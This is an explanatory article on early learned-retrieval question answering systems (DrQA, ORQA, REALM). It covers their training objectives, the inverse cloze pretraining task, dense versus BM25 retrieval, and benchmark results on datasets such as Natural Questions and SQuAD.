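# ORQA, REALM and RAG: the first question answering systems that learned to retrieve, and how their reliability claims have held up

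## Open-domain question answering before learned retrieval

Open-domain question answering is the task of answering a factual question without being given a document that contains the answer. For example, a system asked "What part of the atom did Chadwick discover?" should return "neutron", and it may use any method to find the answer. Much of the research since 2017 has used English Wikipedia as the source of answers.

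In 2019 and 2020, three systems changed how question answering software searches for text. ORQA and REALM came from Google, and RAG from a group centred on Facebook AI Research. Each trained a search component and an answering component together, so that a language model could look facts up instead of holding them all in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The systems were meant to answer accurately, to let an operator update their knowledge by replacing the text, and to let a user trace answers to a source. The RAG paper also reported fewer false statements. All three systems were responses to the faults of two older designs, one that searched with a fixed formula and one that did not search.

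### DrQA: a search engine and a reader

Open-domain question answering goes back to the annual TREC contests for search systems. Early entrants, and later IBM's DeepQA, drew on many sources and relied on the same fact appearing repeatedly. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) introduced DrQA, which used only Wikipedia, where the evidence for an answer may appear just once. DrQA had two stages, and most of its successors kept that design.

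The search stage compares the question with each of 5,075,182 articles and returns five. It treats the question and each article as collections of words and word pairs, weighted by TF-IDF, which gives a term more weight if it is frequent in the article and rare elsewhere. An inverted index, which lists the articles that contain each term, makes the comparison fast. The search stage is not trained on questions and answers.

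The second stage is the reader, a neural network that Chen and colleagues trained mainly on SQuAD, a set of questions, each paired with the Wikipedia paragraph that contains the answer. For each word in a paragraph, the reader estimates the probability that the answer starts there and the probability that it ends there. It scores each short span by multiplying its start and end probabilities, and the highest-scoring span across all the paragraphs becomes the answer. For the Chadwick question, the search should return the article "Atom", and the reader should extract "neutron" from a sentence about James Chadwick's work in 1932.

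Chen and colleagues measured the loss at each step on SQuAD's development questions. The reader gave exactly the reference answer 69.5% of the time when given the right paragraph, 49.4% when given the right article, and 27.1% when the system had to search all of Wikipedia. The answer appeared somewhere in the five retrieved articles for 77.8% of the questions. If the reader had done as well on those questions as it did with the right article alone, the whole system would have scored about 38%, so missed articles cannot fully explain the drop to 27.1%. Five articles contain more wrong spans than one, and for some of the 77.8%, the articles must contain the right string only by accident. Chen and colleagues also attributed the drop partly to the questions, since SQuAD's annotators wrote them while looking at a paragraph and many are ambiguous without it.

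### Five datasets and two measures

That last complaint applies much more to some datasets than to others. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019), which introduced ORQA, sorted five common datasets by whether the person who wrote the question already knew the answer.

| Dataset | Origin of the questions | Writer knew the answer | Example | Test questions |
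|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Google searches | No | What does the zip in zip code stand for? (Zone Improvement Plan) | 3,610 |
| WebQuestions | Google's search suggestions | No | What airport is closer to downtown Houston? (William P. Hobby Airport) | 2,032 |
| CuratedTrec | Logs of sites such as AskJeeves | No | What metal has the highest melting point? (tungsten) | 694 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia collections on the web | Yes | The name of L. Frank Baum's home in Hollywood (Ozcot) | 11,313 |
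| SQuAD | Annotators with a paragraph before them | Yes | Which other AAA club "chose to simplify the divide" (California State Automobile Association) | 10,570 |

People who already know the answer tend to write hints into their questions. SQuAD's question writers also reused words from the paragraph they were shown, which inflates the scores of search methods that match words. People who typed queries into Google saw no such paragraph, but annotators had to find the answers afterwards with help from automatic tools, which biases the data towards whatever those tools find. SQuAD is also a poor test of learned search because its questions come from only 536 articles, and Lee and colleagues urged researchers to stop using it for that purpose.

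The usual score is exact match, the share of answers identical to a reference answer after a script lowercases both and strips punctuation and articles such as "the". This counts some acceptable answers as wrong. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) reviewed 150 answers to Natural Questions that the script had marked wrong, and judged only 93 to be truly wrong. Twenty differed from the reference only in phrasing. Another 20 were acceptable answers that the annotators had not listed, such as a launch pad at the Kennedy Space Center where the reference gave only "florida". The remaining 17 questions, such as one asking for the name of the current Northern Ireland secretary, had no definite answer without a date or a particular article. Exact match probably underrates systems that compose answers freely more than those that copy spans from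 Wikipedia, because copied spans more often match the annotator's wording.

The common measure for the search stage alone is recall at k, the share of questions for which at least one of the top k passages contains the answer string. A passage is the unit of text that the search returns, often about a hundred words. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* that in older search research, recall meant the fraction of all the relevant texts that a search returns. The question answering version is easier to compute and less strict. A passage about neutron stars counts as a success for the Chadwick question because it contains the word "neutron", even if it has nothing to do with Chadwick.

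### Word matching and its ceiling

Later papers used BM25, a close relative of TF-IDF, as their baseline search method. BM25 scores a passage by the question words it contains. Rare words add more to the score than common ones, so "Chadwick" counts for much more than "part". Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and the total for any word levels off at a limit. A length correction keeps long passages from ranking higher merely because they contain more words. The only parameters to tune are two constants, which control the levelling off and the length correction.

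BM25 works well when the question and passage share unusual words, but poorly when they express the same meaning in different words. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz et al., 2020) gives the example "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" A useful passage says that Sala Baker played the villain Sauron, but a word-matching search doesn't match "villain" to "bad guy".

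If a reader only copies spans from the passages it receives, its accuracy cannot exceed recall at k. On Natural Questions, Karpukhin and colleagues found the answer string among BM25's top 20 passages for 59.1% of questions, so even a perfect reader given those passages would fail on about four questions in ten. Giving the reader 100 passages raises the limit to 73.7%, but requires more computation and adds more distracting text.

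Lee and colleagues called this limit a "recall ceiling". Their deeper objection was that a search engine looks for text that resembles the query, while a question leaves out the information it asks for. Finding a passage that supplies the missing information takes more understanding than finding one that repeats the question's words. BM25 is also a fixed formula, so it will return the same passages for a question however often the reader fails because the right one is missing. Chen and colleagues had already named end-to-end training of the two stages as an obvious next step.

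### Vectors in place of words

A search that can learn needs a score with adjustable weights that is still quick to compute over millions of passages. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) supplied the main component. BERT is a Transformer, a neural network that represents each word using all the other words around it. Devlin and colleagues trained it on books and Wikipedia by selecting 15% of the word pieces, hiding most of those, and having the network predict the originals. For any text, BERT produces one vector (a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version) for each word piece and another for a marker at the front. The marker's vector can represent the whole text.

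That whole-text vector is of little use for search without further training. Devlin and colleagues warn that it does not meaningfully summarize a sentence until it is fine-tuned. Ready-made vectors from other language models also did badly. When Lee and colleagues started their search from ELMo's vectors (ELMo is a predecessor of BERT), exact match on the Natural Questions test set was 4.7%, compared with 26.5% for BM25 with the same reader.

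There are two ways to score a passage with BERT. The more precise one feeds question and passage in together, so that the network can weigh every word of one against every word of the other. But it requires a fresh run for each pair, which for the 21 million passages that Karpukhin and colleagues used would mean 21 million runs per question. The cheaper way encodes the two separately and takes the inner product of their vectors:

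s(x, z) = q(x) · d(z)

Here x is the question, z is a passage, and q(x) and d(z) are the vectors that two encoders produce for them. The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results. Because d(z) does not depend on the question, the system can encode every passage in advance and store the vectors in an index. For each new question, it encodes only the question and looks for the stored vectors with the largest inner products. This is called maximum inner product search, and approximate methods can do it without checking every vector. Karpukhin and colleagues used FAISS, a software library that grew out of *Billion-scale similarity search with GPUs* (Johnson, Douze and Jégou, 2017). That paper reports linking a billion vectors to their near neighbours in under 12 hours on four graphics processors.

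Most of the computing time in dense retrieval is spent before the first question. Karpukhin and colleagues needed 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors to encode their passages and another 8.5 hours to build the index, while a BM25 index takes about half an hour to build. Their system then handled 995 questions a second. BM25 handled 23.7 a second, but on a single processor thread, so the two speeds are not quite comparable.

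Separate encoding is fast, but it has drawbacks. A single vector has to represent everything in a passage that a question might be about, before the question is known, so very specific details, such as the title of one book in a series, can become indistinct. Any change to the passage encoder also makes the whole index out of date, which is inconvenient for a finished system but a serious obstacle while the encoder is still being trained.

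### Answering from the weights alone

Other researchers did not use search at all. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, gave BERT sentences with a missing word, such as one stating where Dante was born, and checked which words it ranked highest for the gap. They also rewrote 305 SQuAD questions in this form, and BERT ranked the right word in its top ten for 57.1% of them, compared with 63.5% for a supervised system. Allowing ten guesses makes the test lenient, but BERT had not been trained to answer questions.

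Roberts and colleagues then tested the idea in practice. They took T5, a Google language model that turns input text into output text, and fine-tuned it on questions and answers without any supporting documents. They compared this to a closed-book exam, and systems like DrQA to an open-book one. Accuracy rose with model size, and the largest version, with 11 billion parameters, was competitive with systems that searched. It also avoided the computation needed to search for and read long passages.

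The same paper acknowledges several problems with the approach. The model spreads its knowledge across its weights in a way nobody can explain, so it cannot show a source for its answers. When it lacks an answer, it invents a plausible one, which researchers call a hallucination. Training does not guarantee that the model learns a particular fact, and nobody can explicitly update or remove a fact afterwards. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, add that the size of the network limits how many facts it can store, so covering more of the world means training ever larger models. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, list much the same problems. They call knowledge in the weights parametric memory and knowledge in a text index non-parametric memory, and they built RAG to combine the two.

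### Treating the passage as a hidden variable

ORQA, REALM and RAG keep the search and let it learn from the answers. The difficulty is that many datasets pair a question with an answer and do not identify the passage that supports it. The three papers handle the missing passage as a latent variable, a quantity that the training data do not show, and add up the possibilities. In the notation of Guu and colleagues:

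p(y | x) = Σ p(y | z, x) · p(z | x), summed over all z in Z

Here x is the question, y is the answer, Z is the whole collection of passages, and z is any one of them. The probability that the retriever, the trainable search component, assigns to passage z is p(z | x). It equals the exponential of the passage's inner-product score, s(x, z), divided by the sum of the exponentials for all passages. The probability that the reader gives answer y when it has the question and passage z is p(y | z, x). The sum of the products of these two probabilities over all passages is p(y | x), the marginal likelihood, which is the overall probability of the answer.

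To see why this helps, suppose the retriever gives the article on the atom a probability of 0.2, a passage on Chadwick's schooldays 0.5 and a passage on atomic clocks 0.3, and the reader produces "neutron" from them with probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The marginal likelihood is 0.18 + 0.05 + 0, or 0.23. If 0.3 of the retriever's probability moves from the schooldays passage to the atom article, the sum rises to 0.47 with no change to the reader. Training that raises the probability of known answers will therefore also push the retriever towards passages that help, although nobody has marked them.

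Running the reader on millions of passages for each question is infeasible, so all three systems use inner-product search to find the top few passages and sum over only those. ORQA uses five. Guu and colleagues justify this shortcut by arguing that most passages have a probability near zero. ORQA also departs slightly from the formula by adding the retriever's score to the reader's and converting the total into probabilities in one step.

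Training this way is hard to start. A retriever with random weights picks a few arbitrary passages out of 13 million, and hardly any of them contain the answer, so the sum provides almost no training signal. Lee and colleagues solved this by first pretraining the retriever on unlabelled text with the inverse cloze task.

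## ORQA: learning to retrieve from questions and answers alone

ORQA (Open-Retrieval Question Answering), developed by Lee and colleagues, learned to retrieve passages by training on pairs of questions and answers. The reader in the earlier DrQA system learned mainly from paragraphs that annotators had matched to the questions. Other earlier readers learned from answers alone, but they took their passages from a word-matching search engine and treated the results as correct. ORQA used neither matched paragraphs nor a search engine, so the answer string was the only evidence of whether its retriever had succeeded.

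### Why training cannot start from random weights

Suppose ten Wikipedia passages answer a given question. An untrained retriever that picks five passages at random from 13 million has about a 1 in 260,000 chance of finding one of the ten. Natural Questions has 79,168 training questions, so a full pass through them would probably not turn up a single useful passage. Guu and colleagues explain that this failure sustains itself. A reader that receives unrelated passages learns to ignore them, and the choice of passage then hardly affects the answer, so the retriever gets no useful signal.

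Answers that are common words cause a different problem. The answer to "How many districts are in the state of Alabama?" is "seven". Lee and colleagues show one passage about the state's seven congressional districts and another that lists Alabama among seven states that tax food at the same rate as other goods. Both contain the answer string, as do many passages unrelated to Alabama. An untrained retriever would find these accidental matches far more often than real evidence, so most of its limited training signal would be misleading.

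Accidental matches are common even among the results of a good retriever. *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2021) reports a manual check of 20 training questions from Natural Questions for which a trained retriever's top three passages included the answer string. In 30% of the cases, the passages with the string did not support the answer. For a question about who developed the first periodic table with eight columns, one passage contained the expected name, Dmitri Mendeleev, but described the work of John Newlands. Twenty questions are too few for a precise rate, but they show that accidental matches also occur with answers more distinctive than words like "seven".

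### The inverse cloze task

In the inverse cloze task, the retriever is given a sentence and has to find the passage it came from. This reverses the cloze test, also used to train BERT, in which missing words are filled in from the surrounding text. Any text can supply examples, so nobody has to write questions or label passages.

Lee and colleagues illustrate it with a passage about zebras. The passage lists a zebra's four gaits, then compares zebras with horses, and then describes how a zebra zigzags when chased. Training proceeds as follows:

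1. Take out the middle sentence, which begins "They are generally slower than horses", and treat it as a question.
2. Join up the remaining sentences, on gaits and zigzagging, and treat them as the passage that answers it.
3. Do the same for thousands of other passages. Lee and colleagues used batches of 4,096, so each sentence had one right passage and 4,095 wrong ones, such as a passage about the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin.
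4. Encode every sentence and passage, and adjust both encoders to raise the probability of the right pairing.

In the notation used earlier, the probability in the last step is

p(z | x) = exp s(x, z) / Σ exp s(x, z′), summed over all passages z′ in the batch

where x is now the removed sentence. The wrong candidates cost almost nothing, because each is the right passage for another sentence and needs encoding anyway. Pretraining ran for 100,000 batches, or about 410 million examples.

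The removed sentence refers to zebras only as "they", so the retriever has to infer the kind of animal from the mentions of horses, stamina and predators to match the sentence to its passage. Finding passages that answer real questions requires similar inference.

Shared words are still useful evidence in a search, however, and a retriever that never saw a sentence repeated in its passage would have little reason to learn this. Lee and colleagues therefore removed the sentence from the passage in only 90% of the examples. They tested other rates on the Natural Questions development set, where the complete system scored 31.3% exact match. Always removing the sentence lowered the score by almost 10 points, to below the 24.8% achieved with BM25. Never removing it lowered the score by 6 points, to about the same level as BM25, because the retriever could then succeed just by looking for the same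 string.

Guu and colleagues found that before the pretrained retriever had learned from any questions, its top five passages contained the answer for just 13.9% of the Natural Questions development set. *Learning to Retrieve Passages without Supervision* (Ram, Shachaf and colleagues, 2021) lists better figures for a later version, but they are still below BM25's. On the test set, the later version's top 20 passages contained the answer for 50.6% of questions, against 62.9% for BM25.

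Other pretraining tasks have since done better. Ram and colleagues take two passages from one article that share a phrase, cut a short query from the text around the phrase in one, and train the retriever to find the other. They delete the phrase from only some queries, for much the same reason as the 90% rule. This raised the top-20 figure to 68.3% without any labelled questions. The idea of pretraining on a search-like task has held up well. In *Pre-training Tasks for Embedding-based Large-scale Retrieval* (2020), BERT's hidden-word task barely improved on no pretraining, while a combination of the inverse cloze task and two other paragraph-level tasks helped greatly.

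### How ORQA scores an answer

ORQA uses three copies of BERT: one to encode questions, one to encode passages and one to read. The retriever takes the whole-text vectors from the question and passage encoders, shortens each from 768 numbers to 128, and computes their inner product. Lee and colleagues chose the smaller size so that the finished system would run comfortably on one machine. At four bytes per number, 13 million of these vectors take up about 6.7 gigabytes, while full-length vectors would need 40.

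Each passage has at most 288 word pieces, and the passage encoder also receives the article's title. For each question, the retriever fetches the five passages with the highest scores. The reader then processes the question together with each passage and scores every span of up to ten word pieces, using the vectors of the span's first and last pieces. A passage has more than 2,000 such spans, so over 10,000 compete for each question. The total score of a span is

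S(z, i) = s(x, z) + r(x, z, i)

where s(x, z) is the retriever's score for passage z and r(x, z, i) is the reader's score for span i in that passage. The span with the highest total becomes the answer.

After pretraining, Lee and colleagues froze the passage encoder and trained only the question encoder and the reader, so the index stayed valid throughout training. They argued that freezing should do little harm, since the passage encoder had already been trained on real Wikipedia passages, whereas the question encoder had been trained only on ordinary sentences and still had to adapt to questions. Freezing also let training run on a single machine with a 12-gigabyte graphics processor. The retriever can still learn, because changing the question encoder moves the question's vector, which can bring different passages into the top five.

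Karpukhin and colleagues later objected that the pretraining takes a lot of computation, and they doubted that ordinary sentences are good substitutes for questions. They also argued that passage vectors may not be ideal if their encoder has never been trained on questions. REALM can train its passage encoder during its own pretraining because it rebuilds the index at intervals.

### Learning from matches that may be accidental

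For each training question, ORQA converts the total scores of all the spans in the top five passages into probabilities:

P(z, i | x) = exp S(z, i) / Σ exp S(z′, j), summed over every span j in each of the five passages z′

It then adds up the probabilities of all the spans that match the answer string. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of that sum:

L_full = −log Σ P(z, i | x), summed over the matching spans

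For example, suppose that only three spans compete to answer the Alabama question, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Span | Score | Exponential of score | Probability | Share of credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "seven", in the passage on congressional districts | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 73% |
| "seven", in the passage on food tax | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 27% |
| A span that does not match | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | None |

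The two matching spans have a combined probability of 0.91, so the loss is −log 0.91, or 0.094. Training reduces the loss by raising both matching scores and lowering the third. The upward push on each matching span is proportional to its probability, so 27% of the push goes to the span in the food-tax passage, even though that passage does not support the answer.

If the scores of the two matching spans were swapped, the loss would still be 0.094, but the food-tax passage would get 73% of the credit. The loss therefore doesn't distinguish the true match from the accidental one. Training mostly strengthens whichever matching passage already scores higher, so the retriever's initial ranking matters a lot. Lee and colleagues relied on the inverse cloze task to make it favour passages on the subject of the question. Training on many questions should also weaken accidental matches, since a retriever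 that favours passages on food tax will rarely find the right number of districts.

*Distantly-Supervised Evidence Retrieval Enables Question Answering without Evidence Annotation* (2021) deals with the problem more directly. It describes DistDR, which also learns from questions and answers alone. DistDR retrieves passages, selects those that contain the answer string, uses the reader to filter out accidental matches, and retrains on the rest as evidence.

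Five passages are also too few to learn from quickly. If the answer is in the top five for only about one question in seven, as Guu and colleagues' figure implies, the full loss has nothing to work with for the rest. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second loss, which they called an early update. It covers the top 5,000 passages and ignores the reader:

L_early = −log Σ P_early(z | x), summed over those of the 5,000 passages that contain the answer string

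Here P_early(z | x) is the retriever's probability for passage z, computed over those 5,000 alone. This takes little compute because the passage vectors are already in the index and the reader, which takes much more, does not run. The total loss is L_early + L_full. Training skips questions with no match, which were fewer than 10% of examples.

The early loss covers more passages than the full loss and presumably includes many more accidental matches, since it counts any passage with "seven" in it as a success. The full loss is stricter because the reader can give a low score to a span that does not fit the question. Lee and colleagues did not report results without the early loss, so its contribution to ORQA's accuracy is unknown.

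### Results against BM25

To isolate the effect of learned retrieval, Lee and colleagues compared ORQA with a system that had the same kind of reader but retrieved passages with BM25. The table gives exact-match scores on the test sets, in percent.

| Dataset | Writer knew the answer | BM25 with BERT reader | ORQA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | No | 26.5 | 33.3 | +6.8 |
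| WebQuestions | No | 17.7 | 36.4 | +18.7 |
| CuratedTrec | No | 21.3 | 30.1 | +8.8 |
| TriviaQA | Yes | 47.1 | 45.0 | −2.1 |
| SQuAD | Yes | 33.2 | 20.2 | −13.0 |

ORQA won on the three datasets whose questions came from people looking for information. Its largest gain was on WebQuestions. Much of that gain probably came from pretraining, because the dataset has only 3,417 training questions.

Two examples show how word matching goes wrong. Asked how many senators each US state has, the BM25 system found a passage on Georgia's state constitution and answered "56", while ORQA found one on the US Senate and answered "two". Asked for the New Orleans Saints' symbol, the BM25 system found a passage that described the team as a symbol for its community and returned the name of a stadium, while ORQA correctly answered "fleur-de-lis".

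ORQA did worse than BM25 on TriviaQA and SQuAD. Lee and colleagues attribute this to hints in the questions, which make the task more like ordinary search. A vector of 128 numbers cannot record every word of a passage as precisely as BM25 does. The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The gap on TriviaQA is small, and other faults in SQuAD could account for much of the larger gap there.

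One of those faults shows up in the difference between SQuAD's development and test scores. ORQA fell from 26.5% in development to 20.2% on the test, while BM25 rose from 28.1% to 33.2%. The development questions were a random tenth of the original training data, so they largely concerned the same articles as the training questions. Lee and colleagues used SQuAD's original development set as the test. Because the whole dataset draws on so few articles, a retriever can do well in development by learning which ones tend to contain answers, but this doesn't help when the test uses different articles. This is why they advise against using SQuAD.

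The size of ORQA's advantage also depends on the baseline. Karpukhin and colleagues later reached 32.6% on Natural Questions, just below ORQA's 33.3%, using BM25 and a reader that could process up to 100 passages. The survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) credits Lee and colleagues with the first use of separate Transformer encoders for this kind of search, but calls their gains over earlier systems uneven.

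### Short vectors and specific names

ORQA had trouble with very specific names. One development question asked when *Diary of a Wimpy Kid: Double Down*, the eleventh book in a children's series, came out. BM25 found the passage on that book, and the reader extracted the correct date, November 1, 2016. ORQA retrieved a passage about the start of the series instead and answered "April 1, 2007". Lee and colleagues attributed such errors to the limited information that 128 numbers can hold.

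Luan, Eisenstein and colleagues (2020) support part of this explanation in *Sparse, Dense, and Attentional Representations for Text Retrieval*, a follow-up paper that shares an author with ORQA. They showed that when word counts are randomly compressed into short vectors, the vector length sufficient to preserve a ranking by shared words grows in proportion to the number of distinct words in the longest passage. They also trained BERT encoders to find the passage that contained a given string of words among three million candidates, including near-copies that differed by a word or two. Even with 768 numbers per vector, the encoders did worse than BM25. When the systems ranked only 200 candidates, the gap widened as passages grew from 50 to 400 word pieces.

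There is also a strict mathematical limit. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, considered a search that must be able to return any possible set of k passages out of n, given a suitable query. For vectors of length one, they proved that the number of dimensions d must satisfy

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets and 2γ is the margin by which every passage in the set must outscore every other passage. With 13 million passages, sets of five and γ = 0.1, the formula requires at least 33 dimensions, which ORQA's 128 comfortably exceed. Meeting the minimum does not guarantee success, and in practice Weller and colleagues needed several times as many dimensions even when they adjusted the vectors directly to fit the test. But ORQA does not have to produce every possible set of five. It needs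 one good passage among them, so this limit probably does not explain the Wimpy Kid error.

The question encoder is a more likely cause. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, examined frozen indexes like ORQA's on 20 search datasets. For each query, they used the known right documents to calculate a query vector that would retrieve as many of those documents as possible. On nearly all the datasets, these vectors retrieved at least 95% of the right documents. Trained query encoders rarely retrieved more than 50% on new queries, even after fine-tuning. On one group of datasets that require reasoning, a small encoder retrieved 95.7% of the right documents for its training queries but only 14.8% for new ones. These indexes used vectors of 768 numbers or more, so the result does not show that ORQA's 128 are enough. But it suggests that a frozen index can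 hold much more usable information than a trained question encoder exploits.

Longer vectors did not solve the problem with names either. DPR, the system Karpukhin and colleagues built, uses all 768 numbers, yet *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021) found that it did much worse than BM25 on simple questions about facts from the database Wikidata. DPR handled common names well but confused rarer ones unless it had trained on the same form of question.

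Lee and colleagues suggested combining learned vectors with word matching. Luan and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions by adding BM25's score to a learned retriever's score, and the combination found the answer more often than either method alone. Adding BM25 helped more as passages got longer.

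## REALM: training the retriever during language-model pre-training

Guu and colleagues released REALM (Retrieval-Augmented Language Model) in 2020. It keeps most of ORQA's design but starts training the retriever and reader together earlier, during pretraining on ordinary text. Two of ORQA's three developers also worked on REALM.

### Filling in missing words with a search

Like BERT, REALM learns to predict hidden words in a text, but it first searches Wikipedia for passages that might help. Guu and colleagues give the example "We paid twenty __ at the Buckingham Palace gift shop." To predict "pounds" without a search, the network must have stored in its weights which country the palace is in and what currency that country uses. A passage that describes the palace as the monarchy's London residence supplies part of this information and makes "pounds" more probable, so training raises that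 passage's score for the sentence.

Any sentence in an encyclopedia or a newspaper can serve as a training example, because the words hidden from the model are the correct answer. In REALM, the right passage to retrieve is any that improves the prediction, whereas in the inverse cloze task it was the one the sentence came from.

The sentences and the searched passages can come from different collections. Guu and colleagues took sentences either from Wikipedia or from English-language news, and always searched about 13 million passages from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The retriever scores passages as ORQA's does, and the reader is again a separate BERT network. It processes the masked sentence together with one passage and gives a probability for every possible word piece at each gap. If the hidden term has several word pieces, the reader multiplies their probabilities:

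p(y | z, x) = Π p(yⱼ | z, x), multiplied over the hidden word pieces yⱼ

REALM computes the probability of the hidden term y given the masked sentence x and each of eight candidate passages. It weights each result by the retriever's probability for that passage and adds them up to get the marginal likelihood p(y | x).

After pretraining, REALM is fine-tuned on questions. The question replaces the masked sentence, and the reader scores spans of the passage instead of predicting masked words. Guu and colleagues reused ORQA's settings for this stage, including five passages per question and a fixed index, so fine-tuning updates only the question encoder and the reader. Because almost all the differences between the two systems are in pretraining, a comparison of their results mostly measures the effect of pretraining.

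### Which passages gain

The size and direction of the push that training gives each passage's score follow from the marginal likelihood. Suppose the score of one passage z rises slightly. Its own probability then grows at the rate p(z | x) · (1 − p(z | x)). Every other passage z′ loses probability at the rate p(z | x) · p(z′ | x), because the probabilities must still add up to one. Multiplying each change by the answer probability for that passage, and adding up, gives the rate at which p(y | x) changes:

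p(z | x) · [p(y | z, x) − p(y | x)]

Training maximizes the logarithm of p(y | x), and the rate of change of a logarithm is the rate of change of the quantity divided by the quantity itself. Dividing by p(y | x) gives the formula that Guu and colleagues report:

r(z) = [p(y | z, x) / p(y | x) − 1] · p(z | x)

A positive r(z) pushes the passage's score up, and a negative one pushes it down. Take three passages with these values:

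| Passage | Retriever's probability | Probability of the right answer | Product | r(z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.33 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.24 | +0.50 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.17 |

The products add up to p(y | x) = 0.30. For passage B, 0.80 divided by 0.30 is 2.67. Subtracting 1 leaves 1.67, and multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.50. Passage C is the least helpful, but A loses more because the retriever had given A more probability.

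The pushes add up to zero. Only the differences between scores affect the retriever's probabilities, so one passage can gain probability only if others lose it. Shifting probability to a passage improves the prediction only if that passage gives the right answer a higher probability than p(y | x), the current average of the passages' answer probabilities, weighted by the retriever. In this example, a passage that gave the right answer a probability of 0.25 would have its score pushed down, even though it is more helpful than A or C.

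The answer probability a passage needs for its score to rise also increases as the retriever improves. If one training step changed the scores by the amounts in the table, B's probability would go from 0.30 to 0.48, and p(y | x) from 0.30 to 0.43. A passage with an answer probability of 0.40 would gain score before that step but lose score after it.

Guu and colleagues also note that if one passage makes the right answer certain and all the others make it impossible, the update is identical to ordinary supervised training with that passage labelled as correct. One of their examples comes fairly close. The model has to fill in the word "Fermat" in a sentence saying that an equilateral triangle is easy to construct with straightedge and compass because 3 is a Fermat prime. BERT alone gave "Fermat" a probability of about 1 in 90 trillion. With a passage on 257, another Fermat prime, REALM's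 reader gave it a probability of essentially 1. The average over all eight candidates was only 0.129, so the retriever cannot have given that passage a probability of more than about 0.129. If no other candidate helped, r(z) for the passage would be 0.87, which would strongly push up its retrieval score.

Because of the factor p(z | x), a useful passage to which the retriever assigns a very low probability gets hardly any direct training signal, and one outside the top few gets none. The latter can rise in the ranking only if changes to the encoders happen to move its vector closer to the right sentences. In *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticize summing over only the top passages because it biases the gradient. During training, they add a second retriever that searches with both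 the question and the answer.

### Keeping the signal useful

The retriever learns from this formula only when some passages help more than others. If REALM hid random words, as BERT's pretraining does, many of them would be words such as "of", which the reader can predict from the surrounding words. Every passage would then give the answer about the same probability, and r(z) would be close to zero for all of them. Guu and colleagues therefore used what they call salient span masking, which hides one name or date in each sentence, such as "United Kingdom" or "July 1969". They found the names with a tagger and the dates with a search pattern.

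The technique also helped models that do not search. Roberts and colleagues trained T5-11B, their largest closed-book model, for another 100,000 steps with the same masking. Exact match rose from 32.6% to 34.8% on Natural Questions and from 50.1% to 60.5% on TriviaQA's official test. *Studying Strategically* (2020) suggests that a good choice of masks could matter more than enlarging T5 from 3 billion to 11 billion parameters. Some of REALM's improvement may therefore come from facts that its reader memorized while predicting masked names and dates, rather than from better retrieval.

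Even a name is sometimes obvious from the rest of the sentence. Training would then have to credit arbitrary passages for a prediction that the reader could make alone. To prevent this, Guu and colleagues always include an empty passage among the eight candidates, and it can take the credit when no search is necessary. It also provides a way to measure how much a real passage helps, which they call retrieval utility:

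RU(z | x) = log p(y | z, x) − log p(y | ∅, x)

where ∅ is the empty passage. If a passage raises the probability of the right word from 0.2 to 0.8, its utility is log 4, or about 1.39. A negative value can mean that the passage is irrelevant, but also that the gap needs no outside knowledge or that the fact is already in the reader's weights. Retrieval utility rose steadily during pretraining, and it predicted question answering accuracy better than the overall likelihood did. This is plausible, since the overall likelihood also improves when the reader merely memorizes more.

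Sentences taken from Wikipedia create a different problem, because the collection being searched contains the same sentences with nothing hidden. The passage a sentence came from contains the missing word, so training would sharply raise that passage's retrieval score. If this happened often, the retriever would learn little beyond matching identical strings. REALM therefore excludes that passage from the candidates.

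To avoid the cold start that had threatened ORQA, REALM begins with encoders already trained on the inverse cloze task and a reader initialized from pre-trained BERT. *End-to-End Training of Neural Retrievers for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Sachan, Patwary and colleagues, 2021) reports how much the inverse cloze task improves retrieval. With plain BERT encoders, the top five passages contained the answer for 3.9% of Natural Questions test questions, compared with 32.3% after training on the task.

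### Rebuilding the index while training continues

REALM's pretraining also updates the passage encoder, which ORQA left frozen. Encoding all 13 million passages again after each step would take far too long, so Guu and colleagues ran two jobs in parallel. The trainer, on 64 of Google's TPU processors, updated the weights and periodically sent a copy to an index builder on 16 more. The index builder encoded the whole collection with that copy while the trainer kept using the old index. A new index arrived about every 500 steps, which comes to some 400 rebuilds and more than five billion passage encodings over the 200,000 steps of pretraining.

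The trainer uses the old vectors only to choose candidate passages. It then re-encodes those few passages with the current weights and computes their probabilities and the gradient from the new vectors. An out-of-date index can therefore cause REALM to miss a good passage, but it does not distort the scores of the passages it finds.

Guu and colleagues built the index only once for fine-tuning, although they suspected that rebuilding it would help there too. Sachan and colleagues later tested this on a similar system whose retriever had already learned from labelled passages. Updating the passage encoder as well as the question encoder raised the share of questions with the answer in the top five retrieved passages from 73.7% to 75.0%. The run used 240 GPUs.

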